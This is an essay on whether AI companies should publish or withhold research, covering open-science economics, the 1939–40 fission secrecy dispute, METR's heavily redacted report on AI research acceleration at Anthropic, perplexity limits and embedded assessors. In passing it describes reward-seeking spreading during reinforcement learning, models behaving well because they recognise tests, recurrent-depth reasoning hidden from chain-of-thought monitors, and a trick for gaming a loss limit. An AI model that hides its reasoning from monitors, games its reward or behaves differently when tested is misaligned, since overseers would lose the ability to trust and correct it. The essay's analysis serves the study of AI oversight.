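The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David argued in "Toward a new economics of science" (1994) that science and commercial technology differ mainly in how they reward people, and less in what people study. In commerce, a researcher profits from knowing something that others do not. In science, the credit for a discovery goes to whoever announces it first, and jobs, grants and prizes follow the credit. In their account, scientists publish even when secrecy would be useful to them because they cannot be rewarded for a discovery without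 disclosing it.

Giving credit to whoever publishes first also suits universities, which can see who published first but not how hard someone is thinking. Because a university pays salaries and judges people on their whole record, it doesn't have to buy ideas one at a time, and so avoids Arrow's paradox. But scientists racing for credit often hide partial results until they are ready to claim the discovery.

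If Dasgupta and David are right, the same theory of intelligence would be science if a professor published it for credit and technology if a company kept it secret to make money. They worried that industry could draw so many researchers away from open science that both open science and industry would suffer, because companies depend on universities for trained people and published knowledge.

Another argument for disclosure is that any true account of how learning produces intelligence was true before anyone found it. Nobody made it, so it is not a product, and perhaps nobody is entitled to keep it from others. But keeping a secret is not the same as owning the thing it concerns. An astronomer who tells nobody about a new comet has not taken it away from anyone, and Sutskever's company cannot stop others from finding its principle. This reply seems right to the extent that the complaint is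 about ownership, but a company could still owe the public something for other reasons.

One reason for AI companies to publish is that they have taken a great deal from published research. In *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024), Josh Albrecht of the AI start-up Imbue observes that the most successful AI companies build on work from Google and universities. The philosophers H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls defended a principle of fair play, under which people who accept the benefits of a cooperative scheme should do their share to keep it going. Applied to AI, this principle would mean that companies that profit from open research should add to it.

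Robert Nozick objected that people owe nothing for benefits they never asked for. If your neighbours set up loudspeakers and take turns entertaining the street, he argued, you do not have to give up a day to take your turn, even if you have enjoyed listening. The objection works less well for AI companies, which went looking for the papers and hired many of the people who wrote them. A better reply for the companies is that academics published without conditions and were already rewarded with credit. Companies can also contribute in other ways. In January 2024, for example, several promised computing resources to the National AI Research Resource, a US government programme for academics and start-ups.

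Few people think companies have a general duty to publish what they know; a restaurant, for example, doesn't have to share its recipes. But a company may have such a duty if it promised to publish, took public money on that condition, or created a danger that others need to understand. Fair play supports a more modest duty to contribute something, which a company could meet by publishing a general theory while keeping its core method secret. Commercial incentives and the norms of open science therefore conflict most over short principles that are both theory and method.

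Even a selfish company might hesitate to keep an idea to itself, because it may be bad at guessing what the idea is good for. Albergotti gives the example of RISC, a simpler kind of processor that IBM conceived in 1975, saw no business use for and put aside. Researchers at Berkeley heard about it five years later and developed it with government money, and RISC processors now run in almost every smartphone.

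### Publishing to attract researchers

For about a decade, large technology companies hired academics partly by promising that they could go on publishing. Apple, which had kept its AI research secret, announced in December 2016 that it would let its researchers publish. In a 2004 study of biologists who had received several job offers, the economist Scott Stern tried to measure what this freedom is worth. He compared offers made to the same person, so the results could not be explained by better scientists getting better offers of every kind. Companies that let their scientists publish tended to offer lower salaries, which suggests that scientists will give up pay to take part in open science.

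In a January 2016 e-mail, which OpenAI made public in 2024, Sutskever told his co-founders that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". He added that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI, and that not sharing the science would be fine as long as everyone benefited from the result. Almost ten years later, he declined to explain his own learning principle.

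A company has the strongest incentive to publish when it needs scientists more than it needs secrets, and the incentive weakens as the secrets become more valuable. High pay can also replace the chance to publish, since a researcher who is offered enough money may no longer mind losing the credit.

### Gosset and Guinness

William Gosset published a theory while his employer, the Guinness brewery in Dublin, kept its use of the theory private. He joined the brewery in 1899 and worked on problems such as choosing barley. Brewing experiments were slow and expensive, so he often had only a few measurements, but the statistical methods of the day worked best with large samples.

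In 1908 Gosset published a solution, "The Probable Error of a Mean", in the journal *Biometrika* under the name "Student". One of his examples used a medical comparison of two sleeping drugs on ten patients. On average, the patients gained 1.58 more hours of sleep with one drug than with the other, and the standard deviation of the differences was 1.23 hours. The modern form of his test divides the average difference by its estimated error:

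t = 1.58 ÷ (1.23 ÷ √10) ≈ 4.06

If the drugs were equally good, the ordinary bell curve would imply that a gap this large in either direction comes up by chance about once in 20,000 experiments. But with only ten patients, the standard deviation is a rough estimate. Gosset worked out a curve with fatter tails that allows for this, and under it such a gap comes up about once in 350 experiments. The drug still looks better, but the evidence is much weaker than the bell curve suggests.

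Any scientist could use the method, but rival brewers could not tell from the name "Student" who was already using it or what those users had learned about barley. Guinness benefited too, because the statistician Ronald Fisher extended the method and the brewery could use his improvements for free.

Gosset's arrangement with his brewery, which had him publish under a pseudonym, is harder to copy in AI. Publishing a statistical test does little to help a rival brew beer, but a theory of how models learn may let a rival build a better model with a few lines of code. Gosset also had a salaried career at the brewery, so he could do without public credit. A young researcher hoping for an academic job might not accept a pseudonym.

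### How AI companies changed their minds

Albergotti's article reports that publishing habits changed quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some leading companies asked employees to keep their achievements secret or stop publishing. When Albergotti asked the chief executive of a large AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Anthropic said it would still publish all its safety research but, for competitive reasons, held back findings that made its models more capable. Daniel Zhang of Stanford University said large companies still published many papers, but these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked.

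In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) says that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and that researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

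According to Joshua Berkowitz's blog, DeepMind replied that the rules told researchers early on which work they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. A company can publish that many and still withhold the few that matter most.

An embargo is a compromise that lets the company eventually publish both theory and method, so it doesn't have to separate them. According to Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so a paper held back for six months would often appear after rivals had caught up. The company would lose little, its researchers would get credit late, and other scientists could check the work. The public benefits less if the method is so valuable that the company keeps extending the embargo.

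Yann LeCun, who criticised Vicarious in 2013, takes a stricter view. In May 2024, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he argued with Elon Musk on X that research is not science unless it is published in enough detail for others to reproduce. Meta was then the main exception to secrecy among large American companies, publishing its research and releasing the weights of its Llama models. LeCun's rule is too strict as a definition of science, because Cavendish's measurements were good physics even while they were unpublished. It works better as a rule about what other people should believe, since nobody else could rely on those measurements until they could see them.

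Singh cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 "neolabs", research companies founded over a two-year period, mostly by people who had left larger AI developers. Together they had raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published any code, often just research demonstrations. Most relied on investors' money, so unpublished ideas may be the main thing some of them have to sell.

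The count is a poor guide to theories, however, because a company can release code for a demonstration that explains nothing, or publish a detailed theory without code.

### A theory with authors from competing companies

Researchers at rival companies still sometimes publish theory together. On 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and six co-authors released a paper on how a model's behaviour changes during reinforcement learning. Four of the seven work at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. The others work at OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety organisation Redwood Research. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Apollo's post introducing the paper, examines why some traits become more common during this training. The answer would not amount to a full theory of intelligence, but the framework is meant to apply to many models and training set-ups.

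Trait Selection Decomposition is a framework that quantifies the pressures that make a trait spread, so that researchers can measure and test arguments they have mostly made in words. It was checked on several training set-ups and on models of different sizes.

A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), shows how such a calculation can work. It uses the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. When selection is the only thing changing a trait, the equation is

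change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) ÷ mean of w

Here z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 otherwise, w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's weight, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait tend to gain more weight than the rest.

Suppose a model writes 16 equally weighted answers, and training doubles the weight of each correct one. Four answers mention the grader, and 3 of those are correct, compared with 3 of the other 12. Training raises the total weight from 16 to 22 and the weight of the answers that mention the grader from 4 to 7. Their share rises from 25% to about 32%, although nobody rewarded the model for mentioning the grader. The equation gives the same increase, 0.094 ÷ 1.375, or about 0.07.

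*Trait Hitchhiking* tests this idea in a very simple simulation. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a trait that tended to accompany high quality still spread, while one that accompanied low quality became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, however useful it might have been.

Van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work on many tasks, such as seeking reward for its own sake. A trick for one kind of problem becomes more common only while the model practises that kind. If a developer divides training equally among ten kinds of problem, each special trick gets a tenth of the practice, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward can help in all ten. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post, supports a similar hypothesis with a toy model in which enough variety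 in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is rarer at the start.

The paper discloses a way to work out which behaviours training will encourage, given the model's answers and the rewards they receive. It does not specify which problems to train on, how to reward answers or how to adjust the weights. These are inputs to the calculation that OpenAI and Anthropic can choose privately. The paper also attributes the wider research agenda to Apollo's authors alone, so it does not commit either company to Apollo's views on what developers should do.

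*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much of a method such an equation can leave hidden. For one common training algorithm, it gives the growth of a behaviour in each batch of training as

gain in log-weight = constant × share of answers with the behaviour × their average advantage

A single constant sums up the effect of the training recipe. A behaviour found in 20% of answers, with an average advantage of 0.5, gains 0.10 times the constant. One found in 2% of answers, with an average advantage of 1.5, gains 0.03 times the constant, so the more common behaviour grows faster at first even though it helps less. The Beam team measured the constant in one run and used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. A competitor who knew the constant could not work out the recipe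 from it, because many recipes could produce the same number.

These equations have some commercial value, since a developer that can predict how much a training run will gain could save money by skipping runs that look unpromising. The researchers published them anyway, which suggests that companies do not withhold every commercially useful theory.

OpenAI has been more guarded about letting outsiders see the training itself. In the same week, Alexander Meinke, who co-wrote the paper, complained that OpenAI was limiting Apollo's safety assessment to part of one model's training, as Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said that Meinke had misrepresented the access Apollo was offered. According to Chen, it covered the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and Apollo could ask for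 more.

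## Whether secrecy reduces or increases public risk

AI companies give commercial reasons for hiding their core methods, but they also argue that publishing a powerful method would be dangerous. If they are right, a company might have a duty to the public to keep its method secret. But the people AI puts at risk also have an interest in knowing how large the risk is, and the company with the secret usually holds most of the evidence.

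### The argument from danger

Suppose a careful developer finds a method that makes AI far more capable. The argument for secrecy is that less careful developers would use the method if they had it, that they would get it mainly through publication, and that the careful developer will spend the time it gains on safety. If all three claims are true, hiding the method makes the public safer.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of this argument in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). The less careful developer he worried about was the Chinese state. He thought American laboratories needed to protect both their trained weights and their "algorithmic secrets", roughly what this report calls core methods, from theft. He argued that the methods needed protection sooner because laboratories were already developing the techniques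 that later systems would depend on.

Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of roughly 3 each year, or about 100 over four years. A rival that obtained four years of these improvements without developing them itself would therefore gain about as much as if it had built a computer cluster 100 times as large. He thought US restrictions on chip exports to China raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold, while American laboratories let methods worth at least as much leak out.

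Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would give the leader a reasonable margin for safety, such as an extra six months to make sure a very powerful system was under control. He expected a lead of only one or two months to produce a race with no time for such work.

He also wrote that perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know how to implement a given breakthrough, although more need to know the basic idea. This distinction is similar to the one in the separability claim. But he compared these secrets to those of trading firms, where an hour's conversation could give away a firm's whole advantage. If a secret can be explained that quickly, the theory and the method are nearly the same.

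### The physicists' dispute over fission

Aschenbrenner's main historical example, taken from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, is a dispute among physicists in 1939 and 1940. Experiments at Columbia University had indicated that splitting a uranium nucleus with a neutron releases about two more neutrons, which might split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and others tried to persuade Niels Bohr that physicists should continue this research without publishing it, because Nazi Germany might use the results to make a bomb first.

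By Teller's account, Bohr answered that nobody would ever succeed in producing nuclear energy, and he insisted that "secrecy must never be introduced into physics". His forecast was wrong, but that did not refute his principle about secrecy.

In the autumn of 1940, Enrico Fermi obtained the graphite result that American physicists withheld. When Szilard asked him not to publish it, Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. Walther Bothe made the mistaken German measurement in Heidelberg early the next year. Because Fermi had not published, the Germans had no correct figure to compare with Bothe's, and Aschenbrenner thinks this was decisive in turning their project to heavy water.

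The example is good evidence that withholding a single number can matter, but it may be weaker than Aschenbrenner suggests. Historians of the German project point out that another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the problem to impurities in the graphite, and that the German army chose heavy water partly because it thought pure graphite would cost too much. Withholding Fermi's number might therefore have affected the German project less than it seems.

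Two other episodes from the same years show how secrecy can fail. In the spring of 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris ignored Szilard's appeal and published its own measurement of the neutrons released in fission. Within days, two German scientists wrote to their war ministry about the prospect of nuclear explosives. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. When secrecy covers a whole subject, a rival can infer from it that the subject is important.

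The physicists used their lead to build a bomb before Germany could, rather than to make nuclear energy safe. The case therefore supports secrecy as a way to win a race against a dangerous opponent. To fully support the argument from danger, an AI developer would also have to show that it will slow down or do more safety work once it is ahead.

### Testing the three claims

The claim that rivals are less careful is hard to rely on because each developer decides for itself who is careful. Suppose five laboratories hide their methods because each thinks the other four are less careful than itself. At most one can be right, so at least four are withholding methods from a laboratory at least as careful as they are. Secrecy also keeps a method from everyone, including academics and safety researchers.

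Aschenbrenner could answer that his claim concerns governments, where the differences in caution are larger. Even if the Chinese state would be less careful, that is no reason for, say, Anthropic to hide a method from Google. But a published paper reaches both Google and the Chinese state, so a developer that wanted to inform only Google would have to share the method privately.

Aschenbrenner's own evidence counts against the claim that publication is the main route by which advances spread. He wrote that the leading laboratories had already stopped publishing their advances but that the secrets were still getting out, and he joked that the laboratories were sharing them with Chinese researchers but not American ones. People discussed the secrets at parties in San Francisco, thousands of employees had access to them, and Chinese companies could hire those employees. According to an indictment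 he cites, one Google engineer copied confidential files into the Notes app on a company laptop, saved them as PDFs and uploaded them to a private account.

If he was right, a laboratory that withholds papers without improving its security mainly hides its methods from people who wouldn't steal them. Good security could delay rivals, but it would not stop them from discovering a method independently. Some companies have started to take security more seriously. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

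Outsiders find it hardest to see whether developers use their lead to work on safety. One recent example supports the argument. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was postponing the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and compliance, and that more than 100 others were following. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the delay.

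Six weeks is a large share of a lead that may last only a few months. In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected that American laboratories would by default be years ahead, provided they protected their secrets. Open-weight models are now only months behind, so the laboratories have much less time than he hoped, whether because the secrets leaked or because others discovered them.

Suppose a developer's new system has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, and each month of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If the developer keeps its method secret, it has time for three months of safety work, which lowers the risk to about 7.3%. If it publishes, it has time for only two, which lowers the risk to 8.1%. But suppose publication also gives outsiders a 20% chance of finding a flaw that accounts for half of the remaining risk. The expected risk is then 8.1% × 0.9, or about 7.3%, the same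 as under secrecy. A developer that would do no safety work in the extra time gets no safety benefit from secrecy, and if it would do none at all, publishing would cut its risk from 10% to 9%.

The numbers are invented and leave out what rivals might do with the method, but they show the questions the two sides have to argue about: how much time is lost by publishing, how much of that time would go to safety, and how often outsiders find something the developer missed.

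### Hiding a design as a form of security

Security engineers have long objected to secrecy. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures the machine, so that only the key has to be secret. Designs are hard to keep hidden, and a design that many people have tried and failed to break deserves more trust than one that only its makers have examined.

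Kerckhoffs' argument against secrecy applies to only some of an AI company's secrets. It applies much better to safeguards, such as the systems that watch the company's AI agents for misbehaviour, than to training methods, because outsiders who study a safeguard can test whether it resists attack. A company hides a training method so that nobody copies it, and outsiders who studied it would not be testing its security. A recipe for a dangerous chemical is similar, since publishing it makes nobody safer.

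Outsiders have found flaws in these safeguards. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. Both companies were already using the systems when they were tested.

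Each company made this possible by giving one or two skilled people access instead of publishing its design. That brought much of the benefit Kerckhoffs wanted without showing the system to attackers. Full publication would bring in more critics, but it carries an unusual risk in AI. Models learn from public text, so a detailed description of a monitor could teach a later model how the monitor works.

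### The argument for disclosure

One argument for disclosure is that people exposed to a danger need evidence to decide whether to accept it, and they have reason to doubt the assurances of a company that profits from going ahead. The company should therefore not be the only judge of how dangerous its work is. Democratic governments also need more than the developer's opinion to regulate the danger sensibly.

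Few people can interpret a training curve, but the public can still benefit if independent specialists can, as it does with drug trials. The objection that the public could not use the evidence therefore shows that some expert has to see it, not that everyone must.

The objection that the evidence might itself be dangerous is harder to answer. If the only way to show that a method is risky is to explain it, disclosure spreads the risk it was supposed to reveal. How often this happens varies by case, and the most useful example so far is METR's investigation of Anthropic.

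### METR's report on Anthropic

Researchers at METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on AI. If it was, each generation of models could help build the next one faster, and dangerous abilities could appear with little warning. Outsiders cannot tell from released products alone, because the company may not have released its fastest systems.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR saw scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and the company's own analyses, and conducted about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information altogether.

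METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That estimate depends on how the analysis is done. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

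METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but was very uncertain. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. A person can write code 12 times as fast while the company's experiments take just as long.

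METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, from which the company could redact any non-public information. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version. METR could still say that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It concluded that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

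Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision the same day in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up is commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

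The argument that publishing is dangerous is fairly strong here. METR found that the main danger was speed, and a list of the techniques that made Anthropic faster could make other companies faster too. Unlike a flaw in a monitor, a technique that works does not become safer when more people know about it.

However, McCandlish's argument supports hiding the causes of the acceleration better than it supports hiding its size or likely course, which are closer to a theory than to a method. Anthropic let METR publish the size. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself), it redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A bottleneck is anything that would stop progress from speeding up further, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments.

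METR reported that it saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said that it was not confident and that its view had changed several times as more information came in. Whether a bottleneck will appear may be the most important question in the report for the public, because a one-off doubling of speed is much less alarming than a speed that keeps increasing. Additional experts might also have helped most on this question, since the people who had seen the evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

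### A company as judge of its own danger

METR's other report of the same day gives better evidence for disclosure. In August Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from its models. It had also written a private version, and METR read both.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

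None of these statements is plainly false, and 1.97 is below 2. But someone who read only the public version would have thought the company was well below the threshold, when the private version suggested it might have passed it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

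The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

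It is hard to say how much METR's work influenced that announcement, since McCandlish had already promised an update on where the company stood. Still, the episode shows that an outside reader can help correct a public impression without giving competitors a method. The correction took a comparison between two documents and one number.

### OpenAI's numbers and Anthropic's reply

Seventeen days after METR's report, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* collects several replies from critics of Anthropic's redactions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress and used to work at OpenAI, thanked the company for sharing more than Anthropic had. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode strongly suspected, without inside knowledge, that the unredacted METR report contained Anthropic's equivalent figures. He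 argued that OpenAI's release showed such numbers could not be very commercially sensitive.

OpenAI's release shows that it thought the benefits of publishing outweighed the drawbacks, but not that the drawbacks were small. The two companies may also have had different amounts to lose. Still, Calvin's point weakens any general claim that figures of this kind are too dangerous to publish, because a close rival with a similar interest in secrecy had just decided otherwise.

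Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, 29 days after the redacted report, and Kaplan presented it as a response in kind to OpenAI. Mowshowitz had thought that securities law might prevent Anthropic from responding before 14 December, because the company had just sold shares to the public.

If Calvin guessed correctly about what the redacted report contained, at least one item that Anthropic removed in early November was fit to publish a month later, which would suggest that the redactions went further than necessary. It would not show that Anthropic was wrong about the rest, because a loss curve shows how well models predict text but not how the company improved them. McCandlish's roadmap dealt with the causes of those improvements, which neither company has published in any detail.

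The exchange also suggests that two or three companies could avoid the problem of going first by agreeing to publish the same measurements on the same day. A company that discloses alone bears the whole burden, while one that discloses after a rival gets something in return. If they published together, each company would learn about the others, and the public would learn about all of them.

### A limit on perplexity

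OpenAI published its numbers partly to support a proposal for limiting AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would train a model past the first limit until researchers had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to the current practice of reading a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble.

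A limit on loss would regulate what a system can do but not how it is built, which makes it attractive to companies with secrets. Better algorithms can help a model stay under California's threshold for training compute, but a limit on loss would apply to a strong model however the company had built it.

Because loss does not account for reinforcement learning, a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. According to IT之家, Kaplan also warned that the limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to raise its score without doing the task.

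Kaplan added that Anthropic's larger models had behaved better in its automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where the small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67 (lower is better). If larger pretrained models are better behaved, a limit on pretraining could make things worse. He conceded that larger models are also better at recognising a test, so they may have behaved well only because they recognised that they were being tested.

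He also warned that developers could game the measure. For example, a developer could take a model with a true loss of 0.76 and report predictions that are 90% the model's own and 10% an even spread over every possible token. This multiplies the probability of nearly every correct token by about 0.9, which adds −ln(0.9), or roughly 0.105, to the loss. The reported loss is then about 0.865, above a limit of 0.80. After the test, the developer can remove the mixture and use the original model.

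Only someone with access to the real model could catch this, so a limit on loss lets a company keep its training method secret but still requires it to let inspectors in. Kaplan's own proposals also include access for outsiders. He would test the capabilities of finished models, test directly whether they can evade monitoring, measure how much AI speeds up research, place outside assessors inside the company, and require a delay before a company uses a new model internally to build the next one.

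### When the design itself decides what others can monitor

In most of these examples, a developer can describe the risk without describing the method. This is harder with an architecture called recurrent depth, because the secret design choice is itself what raises the safety question.

An ordinary language model passes its input through a fixed stack of layers and then produces one token. If a problem takes more thinking than one pass allows, the model has to write intermediate steps, and people or programs can read them. With recurrent depth, the model sends its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces anything. In symbols, it repeats

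h ← f(h, x)

where x is the input, f is the block of layers and h is the internal state, a long list of numbers. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues published a language model of this kind with 3.5 billion weights.

Suppose a model has a block of 20 layers. Running the block once per token gives 20 layers of computation between visible tokens, and running it 16 times gives 320. A monitor that reads the model's text gets one token in both cases, even though the second gives the model 16 times as much computation available for hidden reasoning. Researchers can try to read the internal state directly, but that is much harder than reading text.

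Press reports have described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as using recurrent depth. Such reports can give outsiders reason to worry, but to judge how much, they would need to know how many times the model repeats its layers, whether it repeats them more on hard problems, and how much of its reasoning still appears in text. OpenAI can answer these questions, and leaks or informed guesses about the architecture cannot replace its answers.

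Competitors would also learn from the answers, since confirmation that a method works in a leading model is valuable, as the o1 announcement showed. But the basic idea had already been published, and after the press reports any competent rival would have known to consider it. OpenAI could also disclose how much hidden reasoning the design permits, by stating the largest number of layers that run between visible tokens, without explaining how it trained the model to use them.

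There are reasons to worry about monitoring besides recurrent depth. Pachocki expects the main ways of auditing models to become less reliable as loss falls. According to IT之家, Kaplan agrees that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning that never appears in the chain of thought, and noted that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote there when asked. Whatever architecture it uses, a company that relies on reading its models' reasoning should therefore tell the public how well that still works.

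### Disclosure to different audiences

A company can publish some information, give more to a regulator and let an assessor inside the company see the rest. Deciding who should see which information is difficult.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025), written by experts the state's governor convened, says that developers lose little by publishing what their competitors already know. This is a useful rule for deciding what to make public, because the leading laboratories all know much that the public does not. The rule would cover the general idea of recurrent depth, for instance, and probably many facts about how companies test their models.

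A company applying the rule may not know what its rivals know, and has a reason to underestimate it. The rule also doesn't cover facts that are both new to competitors and important to the public, such as an acceleration in research. Somebody still has to weigh the two interests in those cases, and the company should not do so alone.

Unlike an invited assessor, a regulator can demand documents without the company's consent. European officials already have that power over general-purpose models. In the United States, Mowshowitz endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and added that legislators should want to see the full METR report. He accepted the redactions in the public version as a condition of getting one at all. A subpoena would let elected officials see the evidence without giving it to every competitor, as long as the committee kept it confidential.

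The embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with access similar to an employee's, is closest to the evidence. Amodei described this role in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and would like the law to require it. Two companies have already introduced assessors voluntarily, on different terms. The table compares those terms with the terms of METR's earlier investigation.

| Arrangement | Who gets access | What the company may hold back |
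|---|---|---|
| METR's investigation of Anthropic, August to October 2026 | METR staff, with internal data and about 15 interviews | any non-public information |
| Anthropic's embedded assessors, announced 15 October 2026 | six METR staff, with access like an employee's | narrow redactions, but no veto over reports |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, announced in mid-November 2026 | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope | confidential information; it can also ask for delays |

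As written, Anthropic's new terms are much stricter on the company than those that governed METR's November report, but "narrow" could still mean many things. Anthropic said its November redactions were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other developers, and it might describe narrow redactions the same way. The terms will prove stricter in practice if a future report on a similar subject is published with most of its best evidence intact.

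METR's own record shows that heavy redaction is not inevitable. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it notes. That study examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. The evidence is mostly about how models behave and how well companies monitor them, which is of little help to rivals. The November study examined why research was getting faster, and almost any full answer to that would reveal methods that rivals could use.

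An assessor, or a third party trusted by both sides, could rule on each proposed redaction instead of only reporting that redactions exist. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, states that it did not judge whether leaving out non-public evidence was appropriate. If redactions needed such a ruling, the company would have to show how a particular passage would help a rival, and could no longer remove it simply because it was confidential.

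More assessors mean more people who could leak, but the added risk looks small. Aschenbrenner thought that thousands of people had access to the laboratories' most important secrets, and six more would increase that number by well under 1%. The computers of the assessors' organisations may be a bigger weakness. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

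Assessors' independence is harder to secure. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Still, a company that dislikes an assessor's conclusions can decline to invite it back, and the assessor knows this. A legal requirement like the one Amodei wants would help only if the law also stopped companies from choosing and dismissing their own assessors.

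Anthropic compared its assessors to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but bank examiners work for the state and can order a bank to change what it is doing, while METR can only write reports. Bank examiners' findings are also mostly confidential, so the public relies on the regulator to act on them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The examiners had seen many of the problems, but depositors had not, and nobody had forced the bank to fix them in time.

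An assessor without power over the company needs the freedom to publish, because public attention is the only pressure it can apply. There have reportedly been disputes over who controls publication and how much access OpenAI gave Apollo. For the company, a delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness it needs time to fix. But a delay does more harm when progress is fast. If Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, a report published three months late is nearly as out of date as one published six months late a couple of years ago.
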